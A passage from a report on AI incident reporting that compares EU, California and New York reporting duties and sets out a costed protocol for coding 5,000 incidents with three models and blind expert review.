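Public records rely on the press partly because companies have few duties to report harm. Mengesha and colleagues describe the existing duties as narrow and fragmented. These are the main ones:

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | National authorities |
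| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches, loss of control | The state, within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A handful of frontier developers | Much the same as in California | The state, within 72 hours |

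The EU's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. According to the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, the link between the harm and the AI system may be direct or indirect. The European Commission's draft guidance, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), is meant to align with the OECD's framework where possible, but it doesn't cover reports about general-purpose models.

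Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the EU has since postponed the main obligations for many high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Because Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, it may have little practical effect before then.

Under all of these laws, the company first decides whether an event qualifies. A regulator can investigate a report, but it may never hear about an event that the company considered too minor. The bromide poisoning might have counted as serious harm to health under the EU's definition if it had happened in the EU and the provider had learned of it. It would fall far below the thresholds in California and New York.

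None of the laws appears to set rules for using a model to classify incidents. The EU also requires companies to monitor their systems after release, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither the act nor its code of practice for general-purpose models specifies a method of analysis. A company could therefore have its own model sort thousands of complaints and report only those the model marked as serious. Outsiders would not see the sorting errors, because none of the laws requires companies to publish their reports or the complaints that the model rejected.

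### A protocol for 5,000 incidents

Suppose a team wants to publish how many of 5,000 recorded incidents were severe. No published study gives a reliable coding time for incidents, so the hours here assume that an expert needs 15 minutes to read the reports and fill in the form. The team could proceed as follows:

1. **Write the rules.** Two experts code 100 practice incidents from another database. The team uses them to fix unclear definitions and write the prompt, then freezes both.
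2. **Code with three models.** The models come from different developers, and one is a smaller open-weight model. Each codes all 5,000 incidents with company names hidden and stores a reason and a source passage for every label.
3. **Choose cases for review.** An incident is flagged if any model codes it as severe. The team takes every flagged incident and adds 400 at random from the rest.
4. **Review blind.** Experts code these cases in random order, without knowing which ones the models flagged. A second expert codes 200 of them and a third codes 100 of those 200. The team does this part first, and if the experts agree poorly, it revises the codebook before going on.
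5. **Settle the differences.** Experts look at the models' labels only after recording their own. The record keeps both the blind and the final label.
6. **Test for leniency.** The team runs a culprit-swap test on 50 reports, with four versions of each.
7. **Publish and maintain.** Each entry shows whether an expert or only a model has coded it. The team publishes the prompts, model versions and changes, and recodes all the incidents when it switches models.

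If the models flag 600 incidents and the experts confirm 350 of them as severe, the work would take about 640 hours:

| Task | Number | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding practice incidents, two experts | 200 | 15 | 50 |
| Blind review of 600 flagged and 400 random incidents | 1,000 | 15 | 250 |
| Second and third expert codings | 300 | 15 | 75 |
| Settling disagreements | 300 | 10 | 50 |
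| Checking severe cases against the best source | 350 | 20 | 117 |
| Writing versions for the culprit-swap test | 200 | 15 | 50 |
| Corrections and appeals in the first year | 100 | 30 | 50 |
| **Total** | | | **642** |

Suppose the experts also find nine severe cases among the 400 randomly chosen incidents. That suggests the models missed about 99 severe cases among the 4,400 incidents that none of them flagged, with a 95% interval of roughly 50 to 185. Adding the 350 confirmed cases gives about 449 severe incidents, or 9% of the record, with an interval of about 8% to 10.7%. Auditing 100 random incidents instead of 400 would save 75 hours, but if the experts found two severe cases among them, the interval would be about 7.5% to 13%.

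Nine missed cases are far too few to compare developers or years. To publish a trend, a team would need a separate random sample from each year. The interval also accounts only for sampling error, not for the possibility that another team of experts would get a different total from the same 5,000 incidents.

One expert could code the whole record by hand in 1,250 hours, so at this size the models save only about half the time. They save more as the record grows. Hand coding 50,000 incidents would take 12,500 hours, while auditing 400 random unflagged cases would still take 100. Reading all 6,000 flagged cases would take the most expert time, at 1,500 hours. The team could read a random 600 of them and estimate the rest, but then most entries marked "severe" would have no expert label.
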